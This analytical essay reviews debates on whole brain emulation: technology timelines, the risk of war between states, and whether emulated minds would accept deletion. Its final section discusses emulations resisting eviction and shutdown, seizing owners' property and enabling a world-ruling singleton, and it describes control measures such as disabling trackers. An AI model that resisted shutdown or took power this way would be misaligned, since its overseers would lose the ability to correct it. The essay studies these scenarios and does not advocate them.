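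The number of rivals would depend on whether the team published. If it did, every company with scans and computers could begin at about the same time, and wages might collapse before most people had bought any assets. If it kept the secret, it would have a huge workforce to itself, about a million ems on $1 billion of hardware after a 20-year overhang. It might also have few close competitors, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the aims of brain emulation.

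Hanson and Shulman therefore disagree partly because they assume the technologies arrive in different orders. Hanson's one-year lead comes while ems are still expensive, whereas Shulman's national project starts when a government can already run millions of them, which is plausible only if a lot of hardware already exists when emulation first works.

The stored scans would probably make the population more varied than if scanning came last. But a detailed scan destroys the brain, so most scans would come from people who had died, or who had agreed to die before anyone knew the method would work. Employers might find few of the people they wanted to copy among them.

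### Is sooner really safer?

Together, Eckersley and Sandberg's two conclusions suggest that the safest order is scans first, then cell models, then cheap computing. Scans and cell models would provide a varied set of templates for emulations, and expensive computers would keep the number of emulations low for years.

The two conclusions can also conflict. Suppose that governments fund scanning heavily and the cell models take another 40 years. Scanning would then come before understanding, as Eckersley and Sandberg would prefer, but computers would have become a million times cheaper. The initial population would be larger and more varied, and it would appear almost overnight. Eckersley and Sandberg are right to call the second conclusion more dependent on the scenario. It is strongest if the cell models also arrive before computing is cheap.

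Early scans might also turn out to be useless. As Zanichelli and colleagues explain, electron microscopes reveal little about a synapse's receptors or a cell's ion channels, which help determine how strongly the cell responds. If the final cell models need that information, laboratories will have to scan new brains.

Storage is another difficulty. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the raw images of one human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, and Schons estimates the world's total storage at tens to hundreds of zettabytes. The best compression methods they describe shrink such files by a factor of up to 128, so scans of a thousand people would still need roughly 20 zettabytes. A running em needs only a few petabytes, but nobody can safely delete the rest of the image data before knowing which details matter. Preserved tissue would be easier to keep than images, since chemically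 fixed brains can be stored for a long time before scanning.

The first conclusion is more convincing, and Hanson's warning about delaying ems with a ban partly supports it. But early arrival leaves less time to prepare, and Sandberg thinks adapting to emulation might take decades of global effort. Early arrival is safer only if people use the slow years after the first em better than they would have used extra years before it. That seems likely, since governments rarely prepare for a technology nobody has demonstrated.

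Sandberg and Bostrom differ over what else emulation research might produce. In his 2010 post, Sandberg thought it would be relatively good if the research led to early AI, because scarce hardware would limit its growth. According to the reading group's summary of Bostrom's book, an AI based on only a few insights from the brain might be very unlike a human. If so, hurrying towards emulation could first produce a mind less familiar than an emulation.

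### Sandberg's forecast from 2014

Sandberg's Monte Carlo model tried to estimate both the date of the first emulation and the last ingredient. A Monte Carlo model draws uncertain inputs at random many times and counts the results. In each run, emulation arrives at

T = max(H, S, N)

where H, S and N are the dates at which hardware, scanning and neuroscience become good enough.

H is the year in which a project's budget can buy enough computing power for an emulation. To estimate it, Sandberg sampled the level of detail an emulation needs from a distribution centred on detailed electrical models of neurons. He also sampled a project budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a curve for future computer prices based on historical data. The curves eventually level off because he assumed that physics limits how cheap computing can get.

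For the other two dates, he assumed that serious research on scanning whole brains would start at a random time in the next 30 years and succeed about 10 years later, with a standard deviation of 10 years. He gave the neuroscience date a standard deviation of 30 years because he considered it the hardest part to predict. He ran 100,000 scenarios with computer prices from Koh and Magee, then repeated the exercise with an older set from Nordhaus.

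| | Koh and Magee's prices | Nordhaus's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Median date, if emulation ever arrives | 2064 | 2059 |
| Middle half of the dates | 2053 to 2080 | 2047 to 2074 |
| Chance of arrival before 2040 | 2.4% | 10% |
| Hardware never good enough | 20% | 51% |
| Computing last | 56% | 32% |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% |
| Cell models last | 35% | 51% |

When Sandberg uses Nordhaus's price data, the median date hardly moves, but the technology that most often arrives last changes from computing to cell models. This is probably because Nordhaus's prices make computing so expensive in the long run that many of the scenarios in which it would have come last never succeed. Because the result depends on which price data is used, the forecast can't establish which order is likely. Sandberg calls the share of scenarios in which each technology comes last highly model-dependent, and says the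 forecast mostly combines his own guesses.

The model is more useful for showing how large an overhang could be. When computing came last, $1 million could run at most one em on the day of the breakthrough. When scanning or neuroscience came last, the most common results were below 1,000 ems per million dollars, but the extreme results were in the billions or higher. Sandberg wasn't sure how seriously to take those extremes, which require both a surprisingly simple brain and a very late breakthrough.

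In 2014, Sandberg counted only processing power, because he thought computers would have enough storage many years before they had enough processing power. That simplification looks worse now, because memory is one of the main obstacles to simulating a mammal's brain.

### What researchers can scan and record

In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented the newest complete map, which covers a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system (*5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*). It contains more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google maps entire brain and central nervous system of adult male fruit fly*). No larger brain has a complete map yet. The table combines the fruit fly result with figures from Schons and from Zanichelli and colleagues.

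| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Share of neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About ten complete maps | About 50% |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the female brain | Complete for both sexes | About 1% |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished in 2025 | About 80% |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | 1 to 2% |
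| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | Close to zero |

Mapping is getting cheaper. Schons reports that reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project of the 1980s, $214 in the fly and about $100 in recent zebrafish work. Mouse neurons still cost about $1,000 each because they are longer and more complicated. Most of that pays for proofreading, in which people correct the software's mistakes in tracing neurons from one image to the next. A Wellcome Trust report estimated that a whole mouse would take about 100,000 person-years of labour. Schons calculates that newer tracing software from Google could speed up proofreading 84-fold, which would bring the total to about 1,200 person-years.

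The same Wellcome report estimated that 20 electron microscopes could image a mouse brain in five years. A human brain has about 2,600 times the volume, so imaging it in the same time would take about 52,000. Newer methods might be faster. One of them, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until ordinary light microscopes can see the details. It can also label molecules that electron microscopes miss, though nobody had made a complete map with such labels by late 2025.

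Techniques for recording living brains are improving more slowly. The zebrafish recordings capture roughly one frame per second, whereas neurons fire in milliseconds. Schons expects that recording a whole mouse brain neuron by neuron may not be possible until late this century, if ever, and that doing the same for a human brain could be centuries away. Cell models for a human em will probably have to come from other evidence.

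### What the models can do

The roundworm C. elegans is the clearest evidence that accurate cell models could arrive last, after scanning and computing. Biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, and any laptop can simulate its roughly 300 neurons. Virtual worms now crawl towards simulated chemicals, but Schons describes their behaviour as limited and often inaccurate. If cell models delayed human brain emulation for as long, 40 years of falling prices would make computing a million times cheaper by the time the models worked. Part of the worm's delay, though, is because few people have worked on the problem. OpenWorm, the best-known attempt, lists only about 125 contributors after a decade.

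Fly models have advanced further. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes one with 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million connections as a genuine whole-brain model, but with highly simplified neurons. The model correctly predicted which circuits control feeding and grooming. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the fly's wiring into the controller of a simulated body.

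However, lifelike movement is weak evidence that a model is right. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and three colleagues connected a worm's wiring diagram to a virtual fly body by training an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically, but the result was biologically meaningless, as they intended, because the trained network could make up for having the wrong animal's brain. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) takes a more promising approach by leaving the fly's wiring untrained. Realistic movement from that model would be stronger evidence, provided nobody tuned the link to the body either.

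Researchers can test zebrafish models on neural activity, which is a better test than movement. The ZAPBench benchmark measures how well models predict the future activity of more than 70,000 neurons in a real fish. Once researchers finish tracing that fish's wiring, they can check how well the wiring predicts activity in the same animal.

If researchers can't record the activity of a whole human brain, then to build human ems they will have to infer how each cell behaves from its shape and molecules. Holler and colleagues found some encouraging evidence in mice, where the size of a synapse predicts its strength. But Schons calls the wider idea, that a cell's structure reveals its behavior, unproven. A detailed model of one neuron can easily have 50,000 adjustable parameters, and several incompatible settings may fit the same data. The rules of learning would be even harder to infer from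 a scan.

### Computers that can already run 86 billion neurons

Computing has advanced fastest. *FPGAFly* (2026) fits a fly's 166,700 neurons onto one reprogrammable chip. In 2025, Kuriyama and colleagues simulated a mouse's whole cortex, with 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. An earlier model by Jianfeng Feng's group at Fudan University ran 86 billion simple neurons on 14,012 graphics chips. It ran about 120 times slower than a real brain, mainly because the chips couldn't exchange data quickly enough.

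In September 2026, Feng, Lyu and colleagues reported in *CerebroSim* a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, run on 18,432 two-processor nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. They estimated the strength of connections between brain regions from MRI scans and drew the individual synapses at random.

Feng and colleagues reduced the memory their simulation needed by not storing its synapses. The synapses are random and never change, so the software can regenerate them from the same starting number whenever a neuron fires. In a test on part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22 percent of the original. The method wouldn't work for an em, whose synapses hold one person's memories and have to change as that person learns. Feng and colleagues already had a computer big enough for a human brain, but they left learning out because they thought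 biologists knew too little about it to set the parameters reliably.

### Which order the evidence favours

The evidence suggests that cell models will arrive last, though there is a serious chance that scanning will. Researchers have complete wiring maps of the worm and the fly, and computers cheap enough to simulate them, but still lack a faithful model of either. Automated tracing could also speed up scanning more than it speeds up experiments on living cells, which would make cell models more likely to come last.

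Work on small animals may exaggerate how hard it is to model neurons compared with scanning and computing. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, and scanning and computing become harder roughly in proportion, whereas a model of one cell type can serve for every cell of that type. For human scanning, the price per neuron would have to fall 10,000-fold from today's mouse price to reach ten cents, but it has fallen only about 165-fold over the past 40 years. If somebody discovers the rules of learning in a mouse soon, scanning could easily be the last technology to arrive.

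Computing could still be the last technology to arrive if ems must be cheap enough to employ. At $30,000 per chip, the LessWrong post's estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 chips per em implies a machine costing $300 million to $1.2 billion. If prices halve every two years, that cost will fall to $1 million between about 2042 and 2047. If an em needs a hundred times as much computing as the post estimates, this will happen about 13 years later.

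If scans and cell models are both ready before then, the transition will have the slow, expensive start that Eckersley and Sandberg prefer. If they arrive in 2066, close to Sandberg's median date, $1 million will run roughly 900 to 3,500 ems on the first day. On current evidence, the later date and a sudden transition look more likely.

Anyone who wants a slower transition should therefore care most about the neuroscience of small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend, on scientific grounds, collecting activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies to find out which details an emulation needs. This would also speed up the part of emulation research that is furthest behind.

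## Whether the transition would lead to war

If the transition comes suddenly, governments will have little time to decide whether a rival's emulations ("ems") are a threat. Shulman thinks ems would remove some of the reasons states now have to keep the peace. Hanson sees nothing especially warlike about ems, and thinks expecting a war over them makes one more likely. They argued about this in 2008 in the comments under *Emulations Go Foom*.

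### What states would lose by fighting

Hanson had written that self-interest would keep the rich and powerful from devastating others on a whim, as it always has. Shulman replied that self-interest would no longer do this once other people's labour was worth too little to tax or trade for. He expected war to become profitable for many states, with no worldwide system of property rights to restrain them. He also argued that a state that could safely disarm all the others would usually do so.

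The point about labour applies best when a country of ems faces a country of humans. It is weaker between two countries of ems, because foreign ems can do valuable work and both sides can still gain from trade. But conquest would be more profitable than it is now. Most income in rich countries is wages, which an occupying army can't easily capture because skilled people may flee, resist or work badly. In a country of ems, software running on machines would earn most of that income. If the machines survived the fighting, an occupier could wipe them and load its own workers the same day.

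Miller supported Shulman with an example. Ten people on an island share a limited supply of food, and any one of them might live longest by killing the rest. People who could live until the universe ran out of usable energy might face the same choice, he said, if they cared only about themselves and didn't value company. Shulman thought the stronger side would simply disarm the others, even if attack became much easier than defence. But a weaker government might not trust its rival to stop there, so it would have a reason to resist in either case.

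Hanson called Shulman's comments "crazy paranoid rants" and answered that war is rare and becoming rarer, and that ems would displace competitors by costing less, as most new technologies do. Miller replied that war is rare mostly because it is unprofitable, and that more than a third of men among the Yanomamö of Brazil die in warfare. His example shows how much the amount of fighting can vary between societies, but not whether ems would increase or reduce it. Hanson accepted that a war could benefit whoever started it, and asked for good reasons to think that a war during the transition to ems would.

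### How expecting a war can start one

In *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson argued that people can see any conflict as a total war, in which each side thinks the other will settle for nothing less than complete victory. He wrote that such a war exists as soon as any substantial group believes in it. Fighting may not start for a long time, because the best strategy is sometimes to grow quietly and turn the gains into weapons at the end. An economic boom can therefore look like a military build-up. For example, a government that sees its rival buying millions of chips to run em lawyers may worry that the chips could also have military uses.

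Yudkowsky replied that the danger depends on how easily a lead grows. In some fields, nobody can dominate even if the participants share nothing. In others, the leader pulls away if everyone keeps their discoveries secret, but not if they share them. There may also be fields in which one more discovery lets its owner take over the world, however much everyone has shared before. Yudkowsky thought an expectation of war could be self-fulfilling only in the second kind of field, where sharing determines whether the leader pulls away.

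Emulation could fit any of these descriptions, depending on which technology arrives last. Hanson granted that if one group made the last breakthrough in cell models when ems would already cost far less than human workers, it could gain enormous wealth. If that group believed it was in a total war, it might turn that wealth into an overwhelming military advantage.

Whether a state strikes first can depend on both its beliefs about its rival and the available technology. Suppose peace is worth 100 to a state, suffering a surprise attack is worth 10, and striking first is worth V, whatever the rival was planning. If the state thinks its rival will attack with probability p, waiting is worth 100 − 90p, so striking is better if p is above (100 − V)/90.

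| Value of striking first (V) | Chance of a rival attack above which striking pays |
|---|---|
| 40 | 67% |
| 80 | 22% |
| 95 | 6% |
| More than 100 | Striking always pays |

Hanson was worried about p, the probability a state gives to its rival attacking, which careless talk of war can raise. How much talk it would take to start a war depends on V, the payoff from attacking a peaceful rival, on a scale where peace is worth 100. If V is 40, it would take a great deal, but if V is 95, a rumour might be enough. Shulman and Yudkowsky were worried about V. If it is above 100, a state gains by attacking even a rival it trusts completely.

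A state acts on its own estimate of V, which may be wrong. In *Singletons Rule OK* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that a winner-take-all technology only gives somebody the option of ruling the world, and that a decent winner might leave everyone else alone. Hanson answered that anyone who announced a plan to take over the world would seem to be declaring total war on it. He compared such a person to a human who tries to squash an ant and badly underestimates how the ant can respond. A project that couldn't take over the world might still start a war by saying that it would.

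Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) say that one of the two most uncertain factors in the future of emulation is whether the culture around it becomes cooperative or competitive. They think moderately cooperative use is the most likely outcome. A cooperative culture would lower p, but it would give little protection if governments thought striking first was worth more than peace.

### Striking before the balance changes

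A state with a temporary advantage may want to use it before its rival catches up. Miller invited Hanson to ask what the mathematician John von Neumann, who had advocated a first strike on the Soviet Union, would do. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until 1949, and it did not launch such a strike. This only partly supports Hanson, because the Americans had few bombs at first and the Soviet army was very large, whereas Shulman's argument is about a state that can disarm its rivals safely.

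Hanson pointed out that a big new technology makes the future balance of power less certain, which gives the weaker side hope and frightens the stronger. Suppose one state is 10 points stronger than its rival, and the transition changes the gap by a random amount. If the standard deviation of that change is 5 points, the weaker state has about a 2 percent chance of ending up ahead. If the standard deviation is 50 points, the chance is 42 percent. The stronger state therefore has more reason to attack before the transition, while the weaker one has a reason to wait. Once it is clear which state has won the race for ems, the loser has a reason to attack before the winner's ems can build much.

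A country that fell behind might have very little time to respond. If two economies start equal and one begins to double every month, it will be 64 times as large as the other after six months. If the slower country chose to fight, it would have to use the weapons it already had, probably within weeks. If the faster economy doubles every 18 months, as in Hanson's conservative model, it will be only 26 percent larger after six months. The slower country would then have time to negotiate, impose sanctions or build its own ems.

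Early ems would also be easy targets. The first might need tens of thousands of chips in one building, so a rival could set the project back with sabotage or a single missile. The template would be much harder to destroy once the project had stored copies elsewhere. If an attack had a 90 percent chance of destroying each site, independently of the others, the chance of destroying every site would be about 12 percent with 20 sites and 0.5 percent with 50.

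Stored copies would protect the minds but not the machines they run on. In *The Age of Em*, most ems live in a few very dense cities, where a small number of nuclear warheads could destroy much of a country's hardware. A government that feared an attack might spread its computers over many smaller sites, but messages between ems at different sites would then take longer to arrive.

### Losing nine-tenths of the population

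In his paper on superorganisms, Shulman gives another reason to expect war. He imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, one populated by superorganisms and the other by ems who care mainly about their own survival. Whichever attacks first destroys the other completely, but retaliation kills 90 percent of the attacker's inhabitants. If the self-concerned ems attacked, each would face a 90 percent chance of death. Shulman argues that superorganisms would see the same loss as no worse than their everyday deletions, because they could quickly replace the dead as they built new hardware with the spoils of war.

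If a self-concerned em values peace at 1 and death at 0, the attack is worthwhile only if it makes a survivor's life more than ten times as good as life in peace. But a superorganism that cares only about its eventual share of the world's resources would get half of them under peace and all of them, after a delay, if it won. If defeat would leave it with nothing, it should attack whenever it has a better than even chance of winning.

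A population of emulations could recover quickly from heavy losses. After a 90 percent loss, it would need about 3.3 doublings to return to its original size. That would take about 100 days if the population doubled every month, or five years if it doubled every 18 months. A human population growing by 1.5 percent a year would need about 155 years.

Ordinary ems might also be less afraid of retaliation than Shulman assumes. Hanson expects them to archive themselves every few minutes. An em with a copy in a distant vault might survive, though it would have to wait for a machine to run on. Even ems that care about their own survival might therefore risk a nuclear exchange when their human neighbours would not. If humans could still vote, they would have a strong reason to oppose the attack.

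Hardware is harder to replace than copies of ems. Retaliation would kill ems by destroying the computers they run on, and it would probably destroy many factories too. In Shulman's example, the first strike wipes out the other side, so the winner might capture land and minerals but few working machines. It would have to rebuild mostly with what it had left.

A tenth of an economy may not be enough to rebuild the rest. Suppose making chips requires 20 kinds of specialised plant, and each plant has a 10 percent chance of surviving. If the country has three plants of each kind, there is almost no chance that at least one of every kind survives. With 20 of each, the chance is about 7 percent, and with 50 of each, about 90 percent. The surviving ems could still know how to build the missing plants, but they might have to start with cruder tools. Recovery could then take many years instead of 100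 days.

Shulman's example is more plausible if one factory can make everything needed to build another. In *Total Nano Domination* (2008), Yudkowsky discussed factories of this kind, which would assemble products molecule by molecule. He guessed that nobody in 1950 could have taken over the world with a modern computer, because computers depend on a supply chain of chip factories, but that someone with a self-copying factory and a library of designs might have managed it. In his response, *Dreams of Autarky* (2008), Hanson argued that futurists underestimate how much producers depend on each other. He expected that future factories would still need outside suppliers. If he is right, the attacker in Shulman's example could win the war but be unable to replace its dead for a long time.

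A third power would also make the attack less attractive. If one of three equal powers destroys another but loses 90 percent of its own economy, the third is then ten times as large as the winner. If both then grow at the same rate, the winner never catches up. The example is therefore most worrying in a world with only two major powers.

### Three weeks to think

A nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from one continent to another, and human leaders might have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. Early ems, running at about five times human speed, would experience the flight as two and a half hours. Ems running a thousand times faster than humans would experience it as almost three weeks. Officers among these faster ems could study how the radar has failed in the past, argue about the possible causes of a false alarm, and sleep before making a decision.

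But they wouldn't get more evidence. A radar that sweeps the sky every ten seconds produces 180 readings in half an hour. At a thousandfold speed-up, the officers would wait almost three hours for each one. If they asked a human president a question that took ten minutes to answer, they would wait about a week. A government might therefore let its ems decide for themselves, especially if it thought its rival had already done so.

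After a missile launch, ems on opposite sides could talk to each other much more than human leaders could. If a message and its reply took a fifth of a second to travel between continents, the two sides could have 9,000 exchanges in the 30 minutes before the missiles landed. Talking might save them if the launch was an accident or if they could still disable the missiles in flight.

Speed could do more harm before a crisis. In one calendar day, planners running at a thousand times human speed could spend 2.7 years preparing a surprise attack. Their rivals would have only that day to notice. However, the planners would have to use existing weapons, because their factories would work no faster.

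Yudkowsky imagined that, if factories could keep up, the head of a defence agency might learn of a technical advance five minutes before all the rival's weapons included it. In his example, one state is 50 minutes ahead of everyone else in getting a hardware improvement that lets its ems think 50 percent faster. Because the ems already run at 10,000 times human speed, 50 minutes gives them almost a year to look for further improvements.

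Yudkowsky didn't believe that events would go this way, because he expected somebody to build a dangerous AI first. He also noted that the first ems would give nobody an advantage if they ran at a hundredth of human speed. Without such fast factories, his scenario is more realistic for software than for hardware, because a state can install new software, including hacking tools, on all its machines within minutes.

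### When attackers can steal computers

Eckersley and Sandberg argue that the dangers of emulation depend heavily on the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. They think emulation will be comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights over computing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal.

A state that steals computers gains more than one that destroys them. Suppose two states have a million machines each. If one destroys 300,000 of the other's with missiles, it has about 1.4 times as many as its rival. If it captures them over a network instead, it has almost 1.9 times as many, and it can use the extra machines to run ems that look for further weaknesses. The victim may also be unsure who attacked it, which makes retaliation less likely. Malware could delete the ems on a machine without damaging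 the hardware, so the winner in Shulman's example would capture the hardware it needed.

In the earlier table, easy theft increases V and may push it above 100. It also raises p, because each state knows that its rival faces the same temptation. A state could respond by disconnecting its ems from outside networks, but the ems would find it harder to sell their work abroad, and trade is one of Hanson's main reasons for expecting peace.

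Stolen copies would pose a different danger. Hanson warned early on that pirates might put millions of copies to work as slaves. A hostile state might prefer to steal a copy of the officer who decides whether to retaliate against a nuclear attack, then run it through a thousand simulated attacks to learn which ones made the officer hesitate. If the officer failed to fire in 900 of them, nuclear retaliation would no longer be much of a deterrent. The victim could replace the officer, but only if it knew about the theft.

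Storing many copies also makes theft easier. Fifty sites would almost guarantee that a template survived a missile attack. But if each site had an independent 1 percent chance of a break-in every year, the chance of a break-in at one or more of them would be about 39 percent a year. Encryption can protect a stored copy if the keys are kept somewhere else. A running em is harder to protect because the computer has to work with the unencrypted mind.

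One of the scenarios Eckersley and Sandberg explore is called "The Attacker Always Wins". If attackers always won, no state could rely on its computers for long, and each would have a reason to use them against its rivals while it still could. A contributor to the online forum thread *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* wrote that an advanced AI could probably hack or enslave an em easily. That would add to the danger of war if such AI arrived before ems and only some countries had it.

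Recent experience with AI suggests that defenders may do better in the long run. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, the security expert Schneier (2026) expects AI models that are good at analysing software to increase the danger in the short term. He also expects the models to get better at writing secure software, which would eventually give defenders with AI an advantage over attackers with AI. If ems arrive in the 2060s, defenders may have had decades to benefit from this. But secure code wouldn't stop a bribed technician from copying a template or a chip manufacturer from hiding a flaw in the hardware.

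### Whether openness would help

Emulation researchers can publish their methods and software or keep them secret. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness would make emulation safer if people can keep the computers that run ems secure, but may make it more dangerous if the insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They see some reasons to believe that these computers can be secured, so they tentatively recommend open science and free, open-source software.

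Openness would help mainly by making a long lead less likely. If every state can download working emulation software, none has to fear that another will have it months earlier. Governments would also know more about what their rivals could do, and more people would be looking for flaws in the code. But openness would also help thieves if computers are easy to steal. Someone who took over a thousand servers could use free emulation software and a stolen template to run skilled workers on them, which isn't possible today.

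Researchers could reduce the danger of war by publishing the emulation software but not the brain scans. Most of the benefit comes from sharing the method, which doesn't require publishing any particular person's mind. A state that had the software but no good scan would still be behind, so rivals might have to sell each other scans or give each other time to make their own.

Openness has other drawbacks. Publishing the last missing cell model when computers were already cheap could make wages collapse, though this might still be better than a secret project whose owner was tempted to disarm the world. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers have to build partial emulations first, and that these would make dangerous capabilities available to AI developers. Better computer security would not solve that problem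 if the researchers published their results.

### What each outcome would leave behind

Hanson expects that humans could live on their investments if peace and property rights last. In *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), he adds that em cities would probably be toxic to ordinary humans, who would control most of the rest of the Earth. A war could end that arrangement even for people who lived far from the fighting.

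If one side won, it would probably keep the captured machines and fill them with copies of its own ems. People who had invested in the losing country, including those from the winning side, could lose everything. The new rulers might not be cruel, since Yudkowsky stressed that a singleton can choose to leave people alone. But a government that had accepted the loss of 90 percent of its own population would be unlikely to protect other populations well. It would probably keep the soldiers, secrecy and loyalty tests it had used to win the war.

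If both sides lost, most of the survivors might be humans, because they would have been living away from the em cities. They would still have land but would have lost the investment income that supported them, so they would have to work for a living again. Some archived ems might also survive. Scans and cell models would already be available, so computing would be the last technology to arrive, and a second transition would probably be slower than the first. The survivors might try to prevent it.

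An armed peace would divide the world into blocs that traded less with each other. Each bloc would hesitate to send its ems abroad, where someone might copy them, or to let foreign ems near its own computers. Governments would treat the best templates as military secrets and use part of their hardware for guards and weapons. Yudkowsky considered such a future abhorrent because it would waste so many resources on defence and deterrence. If ems couldn't improve themselves fast enough for anyone to take over, he preferred that they set up a common constitutional system under majority control. Hanson agreed that the right sort of singleton might be desirable, but was wary of the total war that might be needed to create one.

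An armed peace would also have to last a very long time from the ems' point of view. With a thousandfold speed-up, ten calendar years would be 10,000 years of em politics, during which ambitious leaders might emerge and promises might be broken. If each em year carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of war, the chance of a war within the calendar decade would be 63 percent. The blocs would have good reason to accept Shulman's inspection treaties early, while humans who remembered earlier wars were still in office.

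## Whether emulations would accept deletion and respect human property

A treaty between states would not settle who holds power within each state. In Hanson's scenario, emulations ("ems") do the work and humans live on investments. This arrangement can last only if ems leave human property alone and accept eviction from their hardware when they can no longer pay for it. Shulman doubted that they would do both, and the economist Bryan Caplan later raised similar doubts about *The Age of Em*.

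### Alice and Bob

In *"Evicting" Brain Emulations* (2008), Shulman starts from the low wages that unlimited copying produces. An em that earns only enough to cover its rent can't save, or take thousands of hours off to retrain when its skills go out of date. Instead, an investor pays to train one em and then copies it. The copies outbid their untrained relatives for hardware, and the investor collects most of the gain. Because training one em can produce millions of skilled workers, Shulman expects investors to pay for retraining after even modest changes in the market, causing a new wave of evictions each time.

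Shulman imagines a Google server farm that runs millions of copies of one programmer, Alice, all specialised in the same programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of Bob, who knows the new one, do the work more cheaply. The Alices know that Google will soon evict them. Shulman asks whether they would comply, or use politics and violence to take capital from its owners. They could look for allies among other ems who also expect to be evicted soon. The owners would have the law on their side, but he thinks numbers, ability and access to weapons often matter more than legal title.

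Shulman concludes that Hanson faces a dilemma. If ems resist eviction, they will probably expropriate the owners of capital, including the humans who were supposed to live on their investments. If ems submit, somebody must be able to make whole lineages accept deletion while most of the population expects the same fate. But anyone with that much control could also use obedient ems to create a singleton, though Shulman doesn't claim that somebody certainly would.

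### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered the next day in *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap*. He argued that eviction doesn't require unusual obedience, since poor societies of ordinary people have accepted mass slavery, the starvation of the poor and the killing of old people who could no longer work. Most of those societies were not totalitarian. He thinks people in rich countries find this hard to imagine because their wealth allows them "luxurious attitudes".

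The history is less reassuring than he suggests, because a society may accept a famine even when the people starving do not. Many of those people were too weak or scattered to resist, whereas the Alices would be healthy, skilled and in constant contact with one another until they were evicted.

Hanson's 1994 essay has a better argument that ems would accept deletion. He thought an evicted em would lose only what had happened since it was last copied, so it might see eviction as little worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much. Ems who felt this way would take more chances and leave more copies, so their attitude would spread. This is convincing for an em copied this morning, but a copy of Alice who separated from the other copies 20 subjective years ago would lose 20 years of her life.

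Hanson suggests that lenders also take precautions, such as fitting hardware with trackers that can disable it, introducing better workers gradually, and not housing ems due for eviction near each other. Lenders could train each family of copies in several skills, so that no single market change would wipe out the whole family, and choose ems who have never revolted, even in simulations. They could also let other Alices own the hardware, so that the person ending an Alice's run would be another Alice.

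If these precautions weren't enough, owners might have to promise ems a retirement, perhaps an endless one at low speed. The cost would depend heavily on the retirement speed. An em that works for one calendar month at a thousand times human speed experiences a career of about 83 years. At the rent given earlier, $20,000 a year for human speed, its hardware costs about $1.7 million for that month. The table shows how much the owner would have to invest at 5 percent interest to keep the em running forever afterwards, if rent falls in proportion to speed.

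| Speed in retirement | Yearly rent | Sum to invest | Share of the career's hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | $20,000 | $400,000 | 24% |
| One-tenth of human speed | $2,000 | $40,000 | 2.4% |
| One-thousandth of human speed | $20 | $400 | 0.02% |

The cheapest retirement would give the em about nine hours of life per calendar year, and in practice it would cost more than $400 because someone has to store the em's memory no matter how slowly the em runs. But a tolerable retirement could cost less than a revolt. Hanson expects societies that avoid both guarantees and revolts to have a substantial competitive advantage. On these figures, an owner who refused to pay for retirement at a tenth of human speed would save only 2.4 percent, and losing a few server farms in a revolt could cancel that saving.

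Shulman agreed that such methods could work, but said this supported his conclusion that Hanson's scenario requires powerful means of control. Hanson replied that lenders already repossess cars and employers check work histories, and neither practice has produced a totalitarian world.

Hanson is right that evicting one group of workers takes much less control than ruling the world. A landlord has to overcome one set of tenants at a time, whereas a singleton needs reliable soldiers, police and researchers all at once. But the difference depends on who can switch off the hardware. If thousands of competing owners each control their own machines, none of them can rule everyone else. A government worried about revolts might well require all of them to install a switch that it controls, though, and that would make Shulman's fear much more realistic.

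### Are human investors like retirees?

Even if ems accept eviction, they might still take human property. Hanson replies that today's workers could rob retirees but don't. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that organising such a robbery would take so much effort that it would be worthwhile only if the victims owned a great deal. Once a majority had robbed one group, it could more easily rob another, and everyone would worry about being next. Retirees also have friends and relatives throughout society, who would hear of the plan early and could retaliate or propose a different victim.

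Hanson cares more about shared law than shared values. In *Prefer Law To Values*, on Overcoming Bias, he compares living among robots far abler than humans to choosing a country to retire in. Neighbours' respect for property matters much more to a retiree than their other values. If the robots settled their own disputes under the same law as humans, they would have a reason to protect it.

But ems could rob humans without giving up law among themselves. American courts enforced contracts between settlers while the government took land from Native Americans. Ems could likewise pass a law that applied only to biological humans, who would be easy to identify. This would make ems fear for their own property only if they thought they could be treated the same way. Workers today expect to become retirees themselves, but as Hanson himself notes, ems don't expect to become human.

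Hanson's own account of what causes violence also counts against the analogy. In 1994 he wrote that short people don't murder tall people because the two groups mix, while neighbouring nations and sharply separated classes do fight. He advised letting ems live and work among humans, and warned against banishing them or treating them as property. Yet in *The Age of Em*, humans live far from em cities and can hardly enter them. A typical em would also experience one minute of human speech as almost 17 hours, so few friendships between humans and ems would last.

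Retired ems could partly make up for the lack of contact. Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, thinks the main long-run danger to humans is a war or revolution among ems, and that slow em retirees would share this danger and help prevent it. Humans would therefore benefit from generous retirement for ems. An em has a reason to defend the property of people who live on savings if it expects to live that way itself, but not if it expects to be deleted.

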